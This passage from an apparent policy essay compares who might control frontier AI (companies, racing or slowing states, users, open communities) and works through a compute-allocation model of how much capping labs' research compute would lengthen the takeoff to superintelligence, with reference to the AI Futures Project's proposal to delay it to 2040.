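| Companies | Possibly 2027 | Perhaps 18 months from automated programming to beating the best experts | About three |
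| States that race | Up to about a year sooner, if they merge labs successfully | Faster | One or two |
| States that slow development | As late as 2040 | Slow by design | Spread across more companies and countries |
| Open communities | Months after the leaders | Mostly set by the leaders | Many |

The account in which companies race one another comes closest to the world that current forecasts describe. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, uses the figures of 18 months and three companies in a worked example. If labs are only a few months apart, several could reach superhuman research during the same takeoff. But if research sped up sharply, even a short lead could become a large difference in capability.

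If users were in charge, labs would presumably spend more compute on answering them and less on research. They currently seem to do the reverse. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from one frontier lab's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to purposes other than serving paying customers.

Gan's model also makes it possible to estimate how much a change would matter. At full speed, labs devote 50% of their compute to making models more capable, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Total compute doubles every six months, so research at a constant share doubles in pace every year. If the research share fell to 10%, the takeoff would last *T* years, where:

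√0.1 × (2^*T* − 1) = √0.5 × (2^1.5 − 1)

*T* ≈ 2.35 years, or about 28 months

Cutting research's share by four-fifths would therefore add only about ten months, because the labs would still be adding chips quickly. The extra time would be useful, but much shorter than the delay people might expect if consumers set the pace. The wait would be far longer if each user had to buy enough hardware for a frontier model. With chips improving by 30% a year, it would be more than 50 years before $1,000 bought what $1 billion buys today.

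Users also control fewer distinct systems than it appears. Two billion people with their own agents might be using copies of only three or four models. Each agent could have different instructions, but the companies that trained those models would still have made the main advances.

State control leads to the widest range of dates. A race between the United States and China could bring superintelligence sooner if each combined its labs, and would probably leave one leading project in each country. The estimated 11-month gain from merging American labs assumes that moving staff and sharing machines would take no time, so the real gain would be smaller. A merger that went badly could even slow research.

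Governments could also use the same authority to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has proposed postponing it to 2040, while making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As a first step within the United States, it suggests requiring labs to use perhaps 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for improving models. The forecasters assume that the safety research would also improve models, by as much as another 5% of compute would, which gives the same 10% as in the calculation above.

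The result suggests why such limits might not be enough alone. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to measure models' capabilities and tighten the limits if progress is too fast. It also thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so the plan would eventually need an international agreement. Nothing like that exists yet, and the 2040 date is a goal rather than a prediction.

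Open communities would probably affect the number of powerful systems more than the date of the first one. If today's lags persisted, they would have comparable models several months after the leaders, unless the first superintelligence improved too quickly for anyone to catch up. Slowing the leaders would also slow some of these followers. Chinese companies currently make most of the best open models, and the AI Futures Project points out that an American slowdown would leave them with weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.
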